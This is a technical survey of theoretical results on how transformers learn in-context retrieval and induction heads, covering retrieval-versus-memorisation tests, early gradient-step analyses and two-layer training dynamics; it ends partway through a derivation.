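# How transformers learn in-context retrieval: what is proved about feature learning, memorisation and generalisation

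## What in-context retrieval is and how a small transformer can do it

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It predicts the next symbol in a sequence, and it can use facts that appear only earlier in that sequence. In-context retrieval is the simplest form of this ability, in which the model answers a query by finding the matching item in its input and using the answer attached to it. Given "Mira violin, Tomas cello, Ines flute, Tomas", a model that retrieves will continue with "cello", although no training text linked Tomas to the cello. The wider ability to learn a new fact or task from the input, without changing the network's weights, is called in-context learning. Retrieval is simple enough to describe fully in mathematics, so researchers can study how training produces it, when training produces a different solution, and what the trained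 model does with material that was not in its training data.

### One task, three solutions

Much of the theory uses a simple classification task. Before training, the experimenters fix K pairs, each an item with its answer. Every training sequence shows n of these pairs and then a query item, and the model must give the query's answer. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studies a version in which the items are random vectors with 63 components, the answers are +1 or −1, and n is 100. The query always duplicates one of the 100 items in the context.

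A model can get this right by retrieval or by storing the K pairs in its weights, which is possible because the pairs never change during training. The second solution doesn't use the context. It is called memorisation, or in-weights learning in some papers.

A third solution becomes possible when the answer is in a predictable place. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences in which a trigger token appears twice, and the model must output the token that followed its first appearance. Each training sequence consists of ℓ random tokens, the trigger, the answer, ℓ more random tokens, and the trigger again. If the second trigger is at position T, the answer is at position (T + 1)/2. With ℓ = 4, for example, the second trigger is at position 11 and the answer is at position 6. A model that attends to this halfway point reaches 100% accuracy on such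 data without comparing any tokens. This positional shortcut fails when the two stretches of random tokens differ in length.

The training loss alone cannot distinguish these solutions, since each can bring it close to zero. The two tasks also allow different solutions. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the copy can appear anywhere among the hundred pairs, so position is useless and a model can either retrieve or memorise. Kawata and colleagues draw a new trigger and answer for every sequence, which leaves nothing to memorise, so a model can either retrieve or count positions.

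### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words in ordinary text and the items and answers in these tasks. An embedding turns each of the V tokens in the vocabulary into a vector of d numbers. Most models also encode each token's position in the sequence. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream at any depth as the input embedding plus the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers.

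Attention moves information between positions. For the position being updated, with vector x_t, the layer gives each position j up to and including t a score:

s_j = x_jᵀ W_KQ x_t

W_KQ is the key-query matrix, which determines how strongly one position attends to another. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Finally, the layer adds Σ_j a_j W_V x_j to the stream at position t. W_KQ determines which positions the layer copies from, and the value matrix W_V determines what it copies. Full-size models build W_KQ as the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, scale the scores by a constant, and run many such units, called heads, in parallel.

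The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It gets information about other positions only from what attention has already added to the vector, which makes it a natural place for memorised associations.

At the last position, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible answer, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

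### Matching, with numbers

Nguyen and Reddy put each item and its answer into a single token, the item in the first d components and the answer in the last. That makes one attention layer enough: whatever attends to the matching item gets the answer along with it. Suppose the items are orthogonal vectors of length one, so that the dot product of two items is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ. Suppose also that W_KQ is β times the identity matrix on the item components and zero on the answer. The matching item then has score β and every other item has score 0. If the match occurs once among the n items, the softmax gives it the weight

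e^β / (e^β + n − 1)

The number β is the match strength, and at β = 0 the model attends equally to everything. With n = 100 and the other 99 answers assigned at random, the formula gives the following figures.

| Match strength β | Attention on the matching item | How often the weighted sum of the ±1 answers has the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 100% |
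| 10 | 0.996 | 100% |

The last column gives accuracy, with ties counted as half right. It starts slightly above 50% because the match is one of the hundred votes, which makes the majority answer in the context weakly informative even without any matching. Once e^β exceeds n − 1, the matching item outweighs all the others combined and the sign is always correct. For n = 100 this happens at β ≈ 4.6, when the match receives only about half the attention. The required β grows with the logarithm of the context length, so it is about 6.9 for a context of 1,000 pairs.

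### The induction head

In ordinary text, an item and its answer are separate tokens, so matching the item alone does not find the answer. For example, the right continuation of the sequence A B C D A is B. To retrieve it, the last A would have to attend to position 2, but the vector there encodes only B and its position. An attention layer that matches copies of A attends only to position 1 and the last A itself.

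The usual solution is an induction head, a pair of attention steps that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces how these heads form in language models of many sizes. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) breaks the mechanism into four operations, which run as follows on the sequence A B C D A.

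1. In the first layer, each position attends to the position just before it. This uses positions only and works the same for all tokens.
2. The first layer's value matrix copies the content of that preceding token into a spare part of the vector. Position 2 now holds B in its main part and A in its spare part. Position 3 holds C and B, position 4 holds D and C.
3. In the second layer, the final A compares its own content with the spare parts of the earlier positions. The match is at position 2.
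4. The second layer's value matrix copies the main content of position 2, which is B, to the final position, and the output layer reads off B.

Step 3 is the matching operation from the numerical example, with its own match strength. Olsson and colleagues stress that the rule works for any A and B. No step relies on a stored table of which token tends to follow which, so an induction head can complete a pair that never occurred in training.

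Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a small two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers on item-answer sequences and inspected all of its weights. They found little besides the following structure. The large weights in the first layer link each position to the one before it. Those in the second layer link each token to positions where the first layer has retrieved that same token, and the output matrix passes on what the second layer retrieved.

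### Why one layer is not enough, and how theorists get by with one

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a single attention layer cannot do the task unless it is very large. For a sequence of length n, the product of the layer's number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers can do it with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and a number of bits proportional to log n.

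The proof uses a limit on how much information one attention layer can pass to the final position. Take a sequence of k pairs, e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k, followed by a question mark. The f's are arbitrary bits, and the e's are all 0 except one, which is also a question mark. The correct final output is the bit that follows the earlier question mark. In a single attention layer, each position's contribution to the final position depends only on the token at that position. The k bits therefore affect each head's result only through their weighted average and their total weight, and neither depends on where the earlier question mark is. Since the output must be correct wherever that question mark is, these summaries, taken across all heads, must preserve all k bits. Their capacity is proportional to heads times dimension times precision, so that product must grow at least in proportion to k.

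*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows by construction that a two-layer transformer can match the last k tokens, for any k, instead of only the last one.

The lower bound assumes that the vector entering the attention layer at each position encodes only that position and its token. Many theoretical papers drop this assumption and include the previous token in the embedding by hand. Kawata and colleagues build each input vector from three blocks: the position, the current token and the previous token. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, use the sum E(current token) + Ẽ(previous token). With a key-query matrix of the form Σ_q λ_q E(q)Ẽ(q)ᵀ, summed over the trigger tokens q, the query q gives the score λ_q to every position whose previous token was q and 0 to every other position, which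 completes step 3 of the induction head.

This device keeps the proofs short, but it means the model does not have to learn steps 1 and 2. A theorem about such a model therefore explains how matching and copying develop, but not how the model comes to link each answer to its item. Putting item and answer in one token, as Nguyen and Reddy do, has the same effect.

### Telling retrieval from memorisation

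A model can fit the training data in more than one way, so experimenters need tests that distinguish these solutions. The two tests that are now standard come from Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters followed by an unlabelled query image.

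The retrieval test uses characters that were not in the training data. Two of them appear in the context, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for each sequence, so only the context can supply the answer. The memorisation test uses characters from training with their usual labels, but the query's character does not appear in the context, so the answer has to come from the weights. Chance accuracy is one half on the retrieval test and about 1 in 1,600 on the memorisation test.

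Nguyen and Reddy run the same pair of tests with vectors in place of images. Reddy adds a test in which a training item appears in the context with the wrong label, and measures how often the model gives this swapped label. A model that does so is using the context rather than the label it learned in training.

A model can score above chance on these tests without matching any items. Reddy's model did so at one stage of training by picking a random label from those in the context. Chan and colleagues guard against this by scoring only the two labels in the context, so that a random pick between them gives an accuracy of exactly one half. They also point out that their retrieval test has new items but no new labels, so passing it does not show that a model could return an answer it had never produced in training. A model can also pass both tests at once, as Chan and colleagues found when some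 characters were much more common in training than others, roughly as words are in natural language.

Neither test was designed to catch a positional shortcut. To check for one, Kawata and colleagues evaluate the trained model on sequences where the stretch before the first trigger and the stretch between the triggers have different lengths. In their training data, the two lengths are always equal.

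### Feature learning and fixed features

A model's features are the internal quantities it uses to compute its answer, and feature learning is training that changes them. In the models above, it mainly changes what attention responds to. For example, when β rises from 0 to 10, a layer goes from averaging over everything to picking out copies of the query.

A fixed-feature learner has its features set before training and learns only how to weight them. The standard example is kernel regression, which Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, use as their model of an in-context learner. It treats a whole input sequence z, examples and query together, as one long vector, and it starts from a fixed function k(z, z′) that measures how similar two sequences are. After training on M sequences z₁ … z_M with correct answers y, its prediction for a new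 sequence is

f(z) = Σ_m c_m k(z, z_m), with c = (G + δI)⁻¹ y

where G is the M × M table of similarities among the training sequences, I is the identity matrix, and δ ≥ 0 is a constant that smooths the fit. Training determines the coefficients c. The similarity function k stays as it was.

A kernel learner can represent retrieval exactly if its fixed features include the right products of input components. Retrieval can be written as the sum Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q), where x_i and y_i are the items and answers in the context and x_q is the query. If the items are orthogonal with length one, every term vanishes except the one for the matching item, so the sum equals the right answer. The sum is a polynomial of degree three in the input, because it adds up products of an answer, one component of an item and one component of the query. It is uncertain how many training sequences the learner needs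 to find the right weights for so many products. Turnbull and Simon study in-context linear regression, in which the examples come from an unknown linear rule and the model must apply that rule to a new input. Their kernel learner comes close to the best possible predictor for unseen rules once it has learned the degree-three part of its target. Retrieval alone is therefore not evidence of feature learning. Feature learning also doesn't imply retrieval, because a feed-forward layer can change its internal features a great deal while it memorises pairs.

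### What the proofs simplify

No proof covers the ordinary training of a full-size transformer. The theorems are about simplified models, and the same few simplifications recur across papers.

- Orthogonal embeddings give each token a direction of its own, so that a wrong item never partly resembles the query. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens for this, and real language models have far fewer. The assumption removes near-matches and interference. In the numerical example the cost is mild: two random vectors with 63 components typically have a dot product of about 0.13 in size where the formula assumes 0, and this lowers the attention at β = 10 from 0.996 to roughly 0.99. With many tokens packed into few dimensions it could be much larger.

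- A merged key-query matrix replaces the product of two matrices that real models train separately. When the two are separate, the gradient on each is proportional to the other, so learning starts slowly if both are small. Merging them removes that delay. It also removes the limit that a narrow head places on how many directions attention can compare.

- Zero initialisation starts every weight at zero, as a stand-in for small random values. Muşat and colleagues use it, together with the next assumption and a symmetry condition on the data, to prove that training only ever moves their model within 19 dimensions, however many parameters it has. What disappears is variation between runs, and that variation can matter. Nguyen and Reddy found that the time until retrieval appears depends exponentially on the starting values, and that at certain values of K some random seeds end in memorisation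 and others in retrieval.

- The population loss averages over the whole data distribution at every step, as if training data were unlimited. This removes overfitting to particular sequences. It does not by itself rule out memorisation, because a distribution built on K fixed pairs still allows the weights to store those pairs. Muşat and colleagues go further and draw new items and answers for every sequence, which leaves nothing to store. Kawata and colleagues prove their main result twice, once for the population loss and once for a finite number of sequences.

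- Few-step training follows only the first one to three gradient steps, often with a very large learning rate. Kawata and colleagues take one step on the value matrix and one on the key-query matrix. An early-phase analysis of this kind identifies which solution the gradient favours at the start. It is silent on the rest of training, during which, in some of the runs that Chan and colleagues report, a model that had begun by using its context shifted towards its weights.

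- Leaving out the feed-forward layer, as Muşat and colleagues do, takes away the component that Nguyen and Reddy hold responsible for memorising. An analysis without it can explain how retrieval forms, but not how it fares against a competitor.

Some analyses also restrict the weights to a chosen form and train only a few parameters within it. Nguyen and Reddy reduce attention to the match strength β and one output weight, and check by experiment that the reduced model behaves like the full one-layer transformer. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang follow training to convergence, which proofs that cover only a few training steps cannot do, but they train only the strengths λ_q in a key-query matrix whose structure they fix in advance to the correct one.

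## How the first gradient steps build a one-layer retrieval head

Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang start training with a key-query matrix that already has the right structure. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) found that a few large gradient steps can produce that structure from scratch, provided the matrix that turns copied tokens into predictions is updated before the one that directs attention. Several later papers reuse their task, their way of interpreting weight matrices, or both.

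### A task with two kinds of bigram

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. Bietti and colleagues measured how often each character follows each other character in a small file of Shakespeare's text, which has V = 65 different characters, and generated sequences of 256 characters from those frequencies. These global bigram frequencies are the same in every sequence, so a model can store them in its weights. In each sequence they also chose a few trigger tokens and gave each one an answer, drawn at random for that sequence, that always follows it. A model can only guess the answer the first time a trigger appears, but after that it can retrieve the answer from the context.

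An ordinary two-layer transformer reached over 99% accuracy on these later appearances when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and 95% when each sequence had its own triggers. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%. With fixed triggers, the two-layer model learned to match only those characters, so its attention layer had memorised which tokens to look for. With random triggers, it learned to match any repeated character.

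To follow individual matrices through training, Bietti and colleagues then simplified the model. They froze the embeddings and most of the matrices that decide what attention copies, leaving them at random values. Freezing the embeddings does little harm because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. They trained only four matrices: a key-query matrix in each layer, a linear feed-forward layer, and the second layer's output matrix W_O, which converts the copied material into scores for the possible answers.

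### Why a gradient step stores pairs

Suppose a model computes the logit of each answer k as U(k)ᵀWx. Here x is the input vector, W is the matrix in training, and U(k) is a fixed vector that stands for answer k. Under the cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of k is p̂(k) − 1 if k is the right answer and p̂(k) if it isn't, where p̂(k) is the probability the model currently gives to k. The derivative of that logit with respect to W is the matrix U(k)xᵀ. Multiplying the two and averaging over the data gives

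−∇L = Σ_k E[(1{y = k} − p̂(k)) U(k)xᵀ]

where y is the right answer and 1{y = k} equals 1 when y is k and 0 otherwise. Each U(k)xᵀ is an outer product. Multiplied by x, it returns U(k) (if x has length one), and multiplied by any vector orthogonal to x, it returns zero.

Gradient descent changes W only by adding outer products, so if the inputs are token embeddings E(i), the trained W is its starting value plus a weighted sum of terms U(k)E(i)ᵀ. A matrix of this form is an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors and returns one member of a pair when given the other. The value U(k)ᵀWE(i) measures the strength of the link from i to k. Random starting weights barely change these values when the dimension is large.

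Inside a transformer, x is usually a sum of several embeddings, only one of which may matter. At the start of training, with W at zero and all V answers equally common, the gradient simplifies to

−∇L = (1/V) Σ_k U(k)(E[x | y = k] − E[x])ᵀ

For each answer, the step stores the difference between the average input when that answer is correct and the average input overall. Any part of the input that does not vary with the answer cancels. Bietti and colleagues illustrate this with an input that adds the answer's own embedding to the embedding of a random position. One step with learning rate η gives every correct link a strength of about η/V, and the position terms cancel.

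### One trigger, two steps

Each sequence has n tokens and one trigger q, drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. The trigger appears once earlier in the sequence, followed by its answer y, and again at the end. All other tokens are random. Bietti and colleagues do the calculation for two layers, but it is shorter for one layer if each position's vector already includes the previous token's embedding Ẽ, so that attention matches on Ẽ and copies the current token.

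Both W_O and the key-query matrix W_KQ start at zero, so every position gets attention 1/n and every answer gets probability 1/V. While W_O is zero, the attention weights don't affect the output, so W_KQ has no gradient and the first step can change only W_O.

The input to W_O is the average of the n token embeddings. On average, sequences whose answer is k differ from the rest at a single position, the one after the first trigger, which always holds k. The difference between the two average inputs is therefore (E(k) − Ē)/n, where Ē is the mean of all token embeddings, and a step of size η gives

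W_O = c Σ_k U(k)(E(k) − Ē)ᵀ, with c = η/(nV)

This matrix links every token to itself as an answer, which is the copying operation of the induction head. The regularity behind it is weak, since with V = 65 and n = 256 a given character appears about four times in a sequence by chance and about five times if it is the answer. The model's predictions are still close to guesswork after this step, because attention is spread evenly over the context and does not favour the answer over the other tokens.

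Now W_KQ has a gradient. Raising the score s_t of position t draws attention to it from everywhere else, and working this through the softmax gives, for one sequence,

−∂L/∂s_t = (c/n)(1{z_t = y} − f_y)

where z_t is the token at position t and f_y is the fraction of positions that hold the answer. The step pushes up the scores of positions that hold the answer and pushes the others down slightly. But W_KQ has no direct access to the answer. It works only with the previous token at each position and the query. Some positions hold the answer by chance, and the tokens before them are random, so their contributions largely cancel across sequences. One position in every sequence holds the answer and comes right after q. If the second step also has size η, what survives the averaging is

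Ẽ(q)ᵀ W_KQ E(q) ≈ c²

while for any other token i the link Ẽ(i)ᵀ W_KQ E(q) is about −c²/V. That is the matching operation, with match strength β = c².

The formula also gives the required step size. Attention concentrates on the match once β exceeds roughly ln n, so η has to exceed nV√(ln n), which is about 39,000 for n = 256 and V = 65. Bietti and colleagues trained with learning rates of 0.2 and 1, so the calculation does in two large steps what real training does in many small ones. At η = 39,000 the right answer has the highest logit but a probability of only about 5%, so the loss remains high.

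In the two-layer version, the first layer also starts with uniform attention, so each position carries an average of all the tokens before it instead of just the previous one. This weakens the matching signal by a factor of about n and leaves unwanted terms that could be as large as n/V. As written, the proof requires V to be much larger than n², so the theorem does not cover the paper's own experiments, where V is 65 and n² is 65,536. Bietti and colleagues call the bound crude and expect that a finer one is possible. A third step, on the first layer's key-query matrix, links each position to the one before it.

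The proof uses the population loss, so it doesn't establish how much data the steps need. Bietti and colleagues measured this for the first step, with five random triggers per sequence. A few batches of 8,192 tokens, or tens of thousands of tokens in total, were enough to recover the links in W_O, and fewer were needed at higher embedding dimensions. For the related task of recalling stored facts, *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) gives a finite-sample condition, under which about V log V samples are needed just to see every token.

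### The order in which the parts appear

According to the calculation, W_KQ should not be able to learn until W_O has. Bietti and colleagues tested this by removing the feed-forward layer, scoring the model only on predictable answers, and freezing selected matrices for the first 300 iterations. The key-query matrices learned nothing while W_O was frozen. When they were frozen instead, W_O still learned the right links, although accuracy stayed poor until attention could change. Training the second layer's key-query matrix with the first layer's frozen was easier than the reverse, and training both together worked best. The first layer learned to look one step back much sooner at early positions than at late ones, probably because a trigger's first appearance usually comes early in the sequence, so most of the gradient comes from there.

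When all the parts were trained together, the model learned the global bigrams first and in-context copying later. W_O again improved quickly, but this had little effect on accuracy until attention sharpened. Changing the data shifted the timing in ways consistent with the calculation. Using fewer triggers per sequence, or only rare ones, slowed the learning of W_O because there were fewer answers to train it on. Drawing new triggers for every sequence seemed to slow the learning of the key-query matrices, which had to store more tokens.

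The same pattern appeared in a more realistic model with trained embeddings, a nonlinear feed-forward layer and normalisation. But with four heads per layer, several second-layer heads shared the copying, so it could no longer be attributed to one matrix.

### Why common continuations end up in the feed-forward layer

In Bietti and colleagues' task, a trigger always has the same answer within a sequence. In real text, the current word often has a common continuation that competes with one that fits the context better. After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is always plausible, but "Mary" may be better if that name appeared earlier. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) adds this conflict to the task. It uses a single trigger, the same in every sequence. Each time the trigger appears, the next token is the sequence's own answer with probability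 1 − α and a generic token, the same in all sequences, with probability α. The best possible model predicts the generic token with probability α and the retrieved answer with probability 1 − α.

They analysed the first gradient step in a one-layer model with a linear feed-forward layer alongside attention, again starting with every trained matrix at zero. The feed-forward layer acts only on the last position, where the token is always the trigger. Its input is nearly the same vector in every sequence, so every training sequence helps estimate the same link, from the trigger to the generic token. The average gradient along that link is about α, and a number of sequences logarithmic in V is enough to estimate it well.

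The value matrix of the attention layer receives an average over the whole context, in which each token has a share of about 1/V. Its gradient towards the generic token is therefore only about α/V, and it is noisy because the number of times a token appears varies from sequence to sequence. A learning rate V times larger would make up for the small gradient but would also magnify the sampling error, so the value matrix needs about V sequences to learn the link reliably. This is why Chen and colleagues attribute the division of labour between the layers to gradient noise. With unlimited data and the same learning rate for both layers, the difference in gradient size alone would make them learn in the same order.

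Once the feed-forward layer predicts the generic token at the right rate, no error remains on that token, and the value matrix learns only from the real answers. It learns to copy tokens, as W_O does in the calculation for one trigger. The key-query gradient then raises the scores of positions that follow the trigger and, among those, favours positions holding a real answer over those holding the generic token. The second effect is weaker than the first by a factor of V, because any particular token is the answer in only one sequence out of V.

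Two conditions limit this argument. The theorem about attention requires α to be at most about 0.38. Chen and colleagues' analysis of how attention comes to avoid the generic token requires that token to be rarer in the sequences than the others, and they note that the result reverses if it is more common. The word "the" would not meet this condition, since it is one of the most common words in English.

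Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on the Shakespeare characters with α = 0.5, which is outside the theorem's range, and still found the division of labour. Within about five steps the model predicted the generic token with probability close to 1. It then learned to retrieve, and that probability settled near the correct 0.5. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer from the trained model, the probability of the right answer rose to about 0.98, so that layer had held nearly all of the tendency to produce the generic token. Which layer holds it depends on the architecture. With a linear second feed-forward layer, removing the first one worked better. With no feed-forward layers, the attention layers have to store the generic token, apparently in a small separable part of their value matrices.

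Chen and colleagues also studied Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. On 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the one-billion-parameter model predicted "the" from about step 10 and began to prefer the right name only after about step 2,000. They then replaced one feed-forward matrix with a much simpler approximation, after searching for the layer and degree of simplification that worked best. At step 14,000, this raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3.

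The same treatment raised the probability of "Spain" after "Madrid is located in" from 0.08 to 0.30. That answer is not in the prompt, so the model must have stored it. These tests separate continuations that depend on the last word alone from those that also depend on earlier words, which is not quite the same as separating memorisation from retrieval. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the edit helped two Llama models and Phi-3 when the prompt contained one worked example, but made all three slightly worse with eight.

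### Attention cannot go first

A well-known proof method for ordinary feed-forward networks takes one gradient step on the input layer, which learns the features, and then trains the output layer to convergence. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves that the analogous procedure for transformers, which starts with one step on attention, fails on a very simple task but works if a step on the output layer comes first. Earlier analyses, including that of Bietti and colleagues, assumed sequences of fixed length.

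The task is to decide whether a string contains a fixed symbol s, one of V possible symbols. The strings have random lengths with no upper limit and average V − 1 symbols, which makes exactly half of them contain s. The model has one attention head. Each symbol i has an attention score and an output weight, and the prediction is the attention-weighted average of the output weights, minus 1. A good solution gives s a high attention score and an output weight of 2, and gives every other symbol zero for both. This task is simpler than retrieval because s never changes, but it isolates the question of whether the attention scores or the output weights have to be learned first.

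A single head must learn both its attention scores and its output weights, because if either is fixed in advance, there is always some target symbol for which no choice of the other brings the loss close to zero. If the attention scores are frozen, V heads are enough, one for each symbol, but a number proportional to √V is not, at least if the output weights are not too large.

Training attention before the output layer fails for a related reason. The gradient on the attention scores depends on how the output weights differ between symbols, and those differences initially contain no information about s. For every choice of initial output weights and attention step size, there is a target symbol for which the loss stays above a fixed constant, even if the best possible output layer is then used.

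Han and Ghoshdastidar then prove that training from zero initialization succeeds in three phases: one step on the output weights, one on attention, and then ordinary training of the output weights. The step sizes are again large. For V = 50, a target loss of 0.01 and a first step of size 24, the theorem requires an attention step of size more than 21,000 and about 2,260 further steps on the output weights. With finite data, a number of samples proportional to V ln V + (ln V)/ε is enough to reach a loss of ε.

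They also tried the different orders on other tasks, including a version of Bietti and colleagues' in-context bigram task in which each position is already linked to the previous one. These are the averages over 50 runs from random starting weights.

| Training plan | Finding a symbol: accuracy | In-context bigrams: accuracy | In-context bigrams: training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 1.00 | 1.00 | at most 0.001 |
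| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.02 | 3.90 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.70 |
| One attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| One output step, then one attention step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output | 1.00 | 1.00 | at most 0.001 |

The fifth row agrees with the calculation for one trigger. Two steps in the right order make the correct answer the most likely one. The loss, however, stays not far below 3.91, the value for a uniform guess among 50 tokens, until the third phase brings it down.

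The exception among the six tasks was checking that a string contained both of two symbols. Training attention alone reached 0.94, about the same as the three-phase plan at 0.93, while joint training reached 0.99. The model had four heads with random output weights, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads happened to favour a target symbol from the start, which gave their attention a useful gradient immediately. The required order may therefore matter less in wide models, which include all large models.

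### After the first steps

Early-phase proofs get the order of events right in most of these experiments, and they explain it by a mechanism that anyone can check by hand. Kawata and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to work out when the first steps favour matching over position. These conclusions don't necessarily hold later in training. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives formulas for the early weights of a transformer with any number of layers, but guarantees them only while the learning rate times the number of steps is small, at most about 0.04 for two layers and a context of 256 tokens.

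Later training can move the weights away from the structure that the first steps built. Bietti and colleagues found that W_O and the feed-forward layer began to compete late in training, and both drifted somewhat from the memories that the theory had assigned to them. Han and Ghoshdastidar note that their analysis, which splits training into phases, cannot explain why the output weight on the target symbol overshoots and then falls back while attention sharpens in joint training.

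Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang give the clearest counterexample to the first-step argument, which suggests that W_KQ should end up pointing in the direction of the pure matching memory for a trigger. They fixed every other matrix at its ideal value and ran gradient descent on W_KQ from zero, in a task with one trigger and two possible answers. They prove that for some distributions of sentences, W_KQ does not converge to that direction, however long training continues. The cosine between the learned matrix and the ideal one tends to 2/√12, or about 0.58, so a third of the learned matrix's squared norm lies in the matching pattern. In their experiments, models with a freely trained W_KQ could still reach zero training loss, but they failed on answers that had not occurred in training.

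## How two attention layers learn to match and copy, and how long it takes

The one-layer calculations start from vectors that already hold the previous token. A two-layer transformer has to learn to carry each item to the position of its answer, and its second layer has to learn to match on the carried item. Neither ability is useful without the other, and proofs about two-layer training differ mainly in how they get around this dependence.

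### Finding what each token depends on

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, assign each position at most one earlier position as its parent and keep the parents fixed throughout training. For each sequence they draw a new table π, in which π(b | a) is the probability that token b follows token a. They draw each token from the row of π for its parent's token, or from the long-run frequencies μ of π if it has no parent. The last token is uniformly random, and the model must predict its successor. If every parent is the position just before, the sequence is a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the previous one. If position 1 is the parent of 2, 3 of 4 and so on, the sequence is a list of item-answer pairs.

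An induction head solves the task if its first layer fetches each position's parent and its second layer averages over all the matches. This version, called a statistical induction head, returns the frequency with which each token has followed the current one.

The proof analyses the training of two matrices. One holds a first-layer attention score for every pair of positions, and the other holds the second layer's matching scores between tokens. In the first of two training stages, only the first layer learns, while the second layer's matrix stays fixed at a small multiple β₀ of the identity. In the second stage, only the second layer learns.

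Because β₀ is positive, the last position already attends slightly more to any position where the first layer has brought a copy of the query. Suppose the score from position i to position j rises. Then i receives more of j's token, and whenever that token equals the query, the token at i gets more weight in the prediction. This lowers the loss if the token at i is a likely successor of the token at j. Averaged over the data, the push on this score is proportional to β₀ and increases with

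g_ij = E[Σ_{a,b} (π(b | a)/μ(b)) · P(s_j = a, s_i = b)] − 1

where s_i is the token at position i. When j is the parent of i, this quantity is the χ² mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Any other earlier token is related to s_i only by way of the parent, and information cannot increase along such a chain, so g_ij is smaller there.

Suppose there are two tokens, and that half of the training sequences repeat the previous token with probability 0.9 while the other half switch with probability 0.9. The formula then gives a score of 0.64 for the previous position, 0 for two positions back and 0.41 for three back. A position's score for attending to itself is also 0, but this depends on the theorem's assumption that every transition has the same average probability over the training distribution. If all the sequences tended to repeat, a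 position's own score would be 0.8 and exceed the parent's.

The parent keeps its lead throughout the first stage and ends up with all but about 1/n of the attention. In the second stage the match strength grows to about log n, and for long sequences the loss comes close to the best possible value. The theorem requires n to be much larger than V, the reverse of the condition in Bietti and colleagues' proof. It shows that suitable step sizes and numbers of steps exist but gives no formula for the training time.

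The proof avoids the circular dependence between the layers by starting the second layer with a weak version of the right match, of strength β₀. If β₀ were 0, the first layer's weights would never change. In experiments, however, Nichani and colleagues trained all the matrices of a two-layer transformer together from zero, and it reached the same weight pattern. Over 20 random choices of parents, the first layer gave the correct parent 84% of its attention on average.

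### Nineteen numbers, three of which matter

Muşat and colleagues analyse joint training directly. Each sequence contains n item-answer pairs followed by a query, which is one of the items. Items, answers and position markers are random vectors with d components, drawn anew for each sequence. Each answer's position marker is its item's marker with the two halves swapped, and this swap, written M, is the only information linking an answer to its item. Because the markers are random, the model cannot learn to attend to a fixed position. The loss is the squared distance between the model's output vector and the correct answer's vector.

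The model has 28d² weights, or 28,672 for d = 32. A symmetry argument proves that training explores only 19 dimensions of this space. The distribution of items and answers has no preferred direction, so applying the same rotation or reflection E to all of them leaves the average gradient unchanged. But if the weights have had the 19-number form so far, applying E also turns every gradient block G that relates items or answers to each other into EᵀGE. Hence G = EᵀGE for every E. Flipping the sign of one coordinate reverses the sign of every off-diagonal entry in that row and column, so those entries must be zero. Swapping two coordinates exchanges two diagonal entries, so all diagonal entries must be equal. Each such block is therefore one number times the identity.

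Blocks that relate position markers to each other are described by two numbers, the coefficients of the identity and M, because only rotations compatible with the swap are available. Blocks that mix items with positions are zero, because flipping the sign of all the position markers would flip the sign of these blocks. This leaves 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output matrix. Zero weights have this form, and each gradient step preserves it.

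Only three of the 19 numbers grow large, and they are the three parts of an induction head. The number α sets how strongly the first layer links each answer to its item, β sets the match strength in the second layer, and γ is the output weight on what the second layer retrieves.

When Muşat and colleagues held the other sixteen at zero, these three followed nearly the same curves as before and grew slightly faster. The proof about timing assumes this experimental finding.

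### Why the output comes first and the link to the item last

The timing proof also assumes orthogonal inputs of length one, a query that always refers to the last pair, and infinitesimally small gradient steps. The loss then depends only on α, β, γ and n. For large n, and as long as attention is still nearly uniform, the equations of motion reduce to

dγ/dt ≈ (1 − γ)/n

dβ/dt ≈ γe^α/(2n²)

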